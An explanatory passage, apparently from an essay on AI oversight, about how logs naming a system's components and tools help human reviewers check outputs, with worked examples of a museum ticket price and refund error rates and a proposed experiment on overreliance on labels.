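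Naming the component can save an overseer effort when that component is known to do one job reliably. In the museum example, the system multiplied 30 visitors by an outdated price of $12. If the log shows that an ordinary calculator did the multiplication, the overseer can check just the two inputs and skip the arithmetic. The log has to include those inputs, though, because the overseer couldn't tell from the component's name that the price was wrong.

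Overseers can also learn from a component's absence from the log. If a visitor asks for today's ticket price and the log shows that the system never ran a search or opened a file, the overseer can tell, without checking the price, that it didn't come from a fresh look at the museum's website. This works for tasks that require a particular tool, such as looking up current information or running a program's tests, as long as the log records every tool the system can use.

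Knowing which component produced an output could also help an overseer decide which outputs to check. Suppose one component calculates 900 of a company's refunds and gets 1% of them wrong, while another calculates the remaining 100 and gets 20% wrong. An employee with time to check 100 refunds would find about three errors by picking at random, but 20 by checking everything from the second component. Each check takes just as much work, but the employee can use the component's name to estimate how likely a refund is to be wrong, if the company has records of past errors.

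The same labels could make people rely on the AI too much if they treat a label as a sign that the output is correct. An employee who sees "calculator" next to $360 may accept the total without checking the ticket price, much as novices were more satisfied with a bad explanation when it mentioned the frontal lobe. A company could measure both effects by planting errors whose causes it knows and giving two groups of reviewers the same outputs, with component names for only one group. It would then need to count how many wrong payments each group stopped, how many correct ones they held up, and how long they took.
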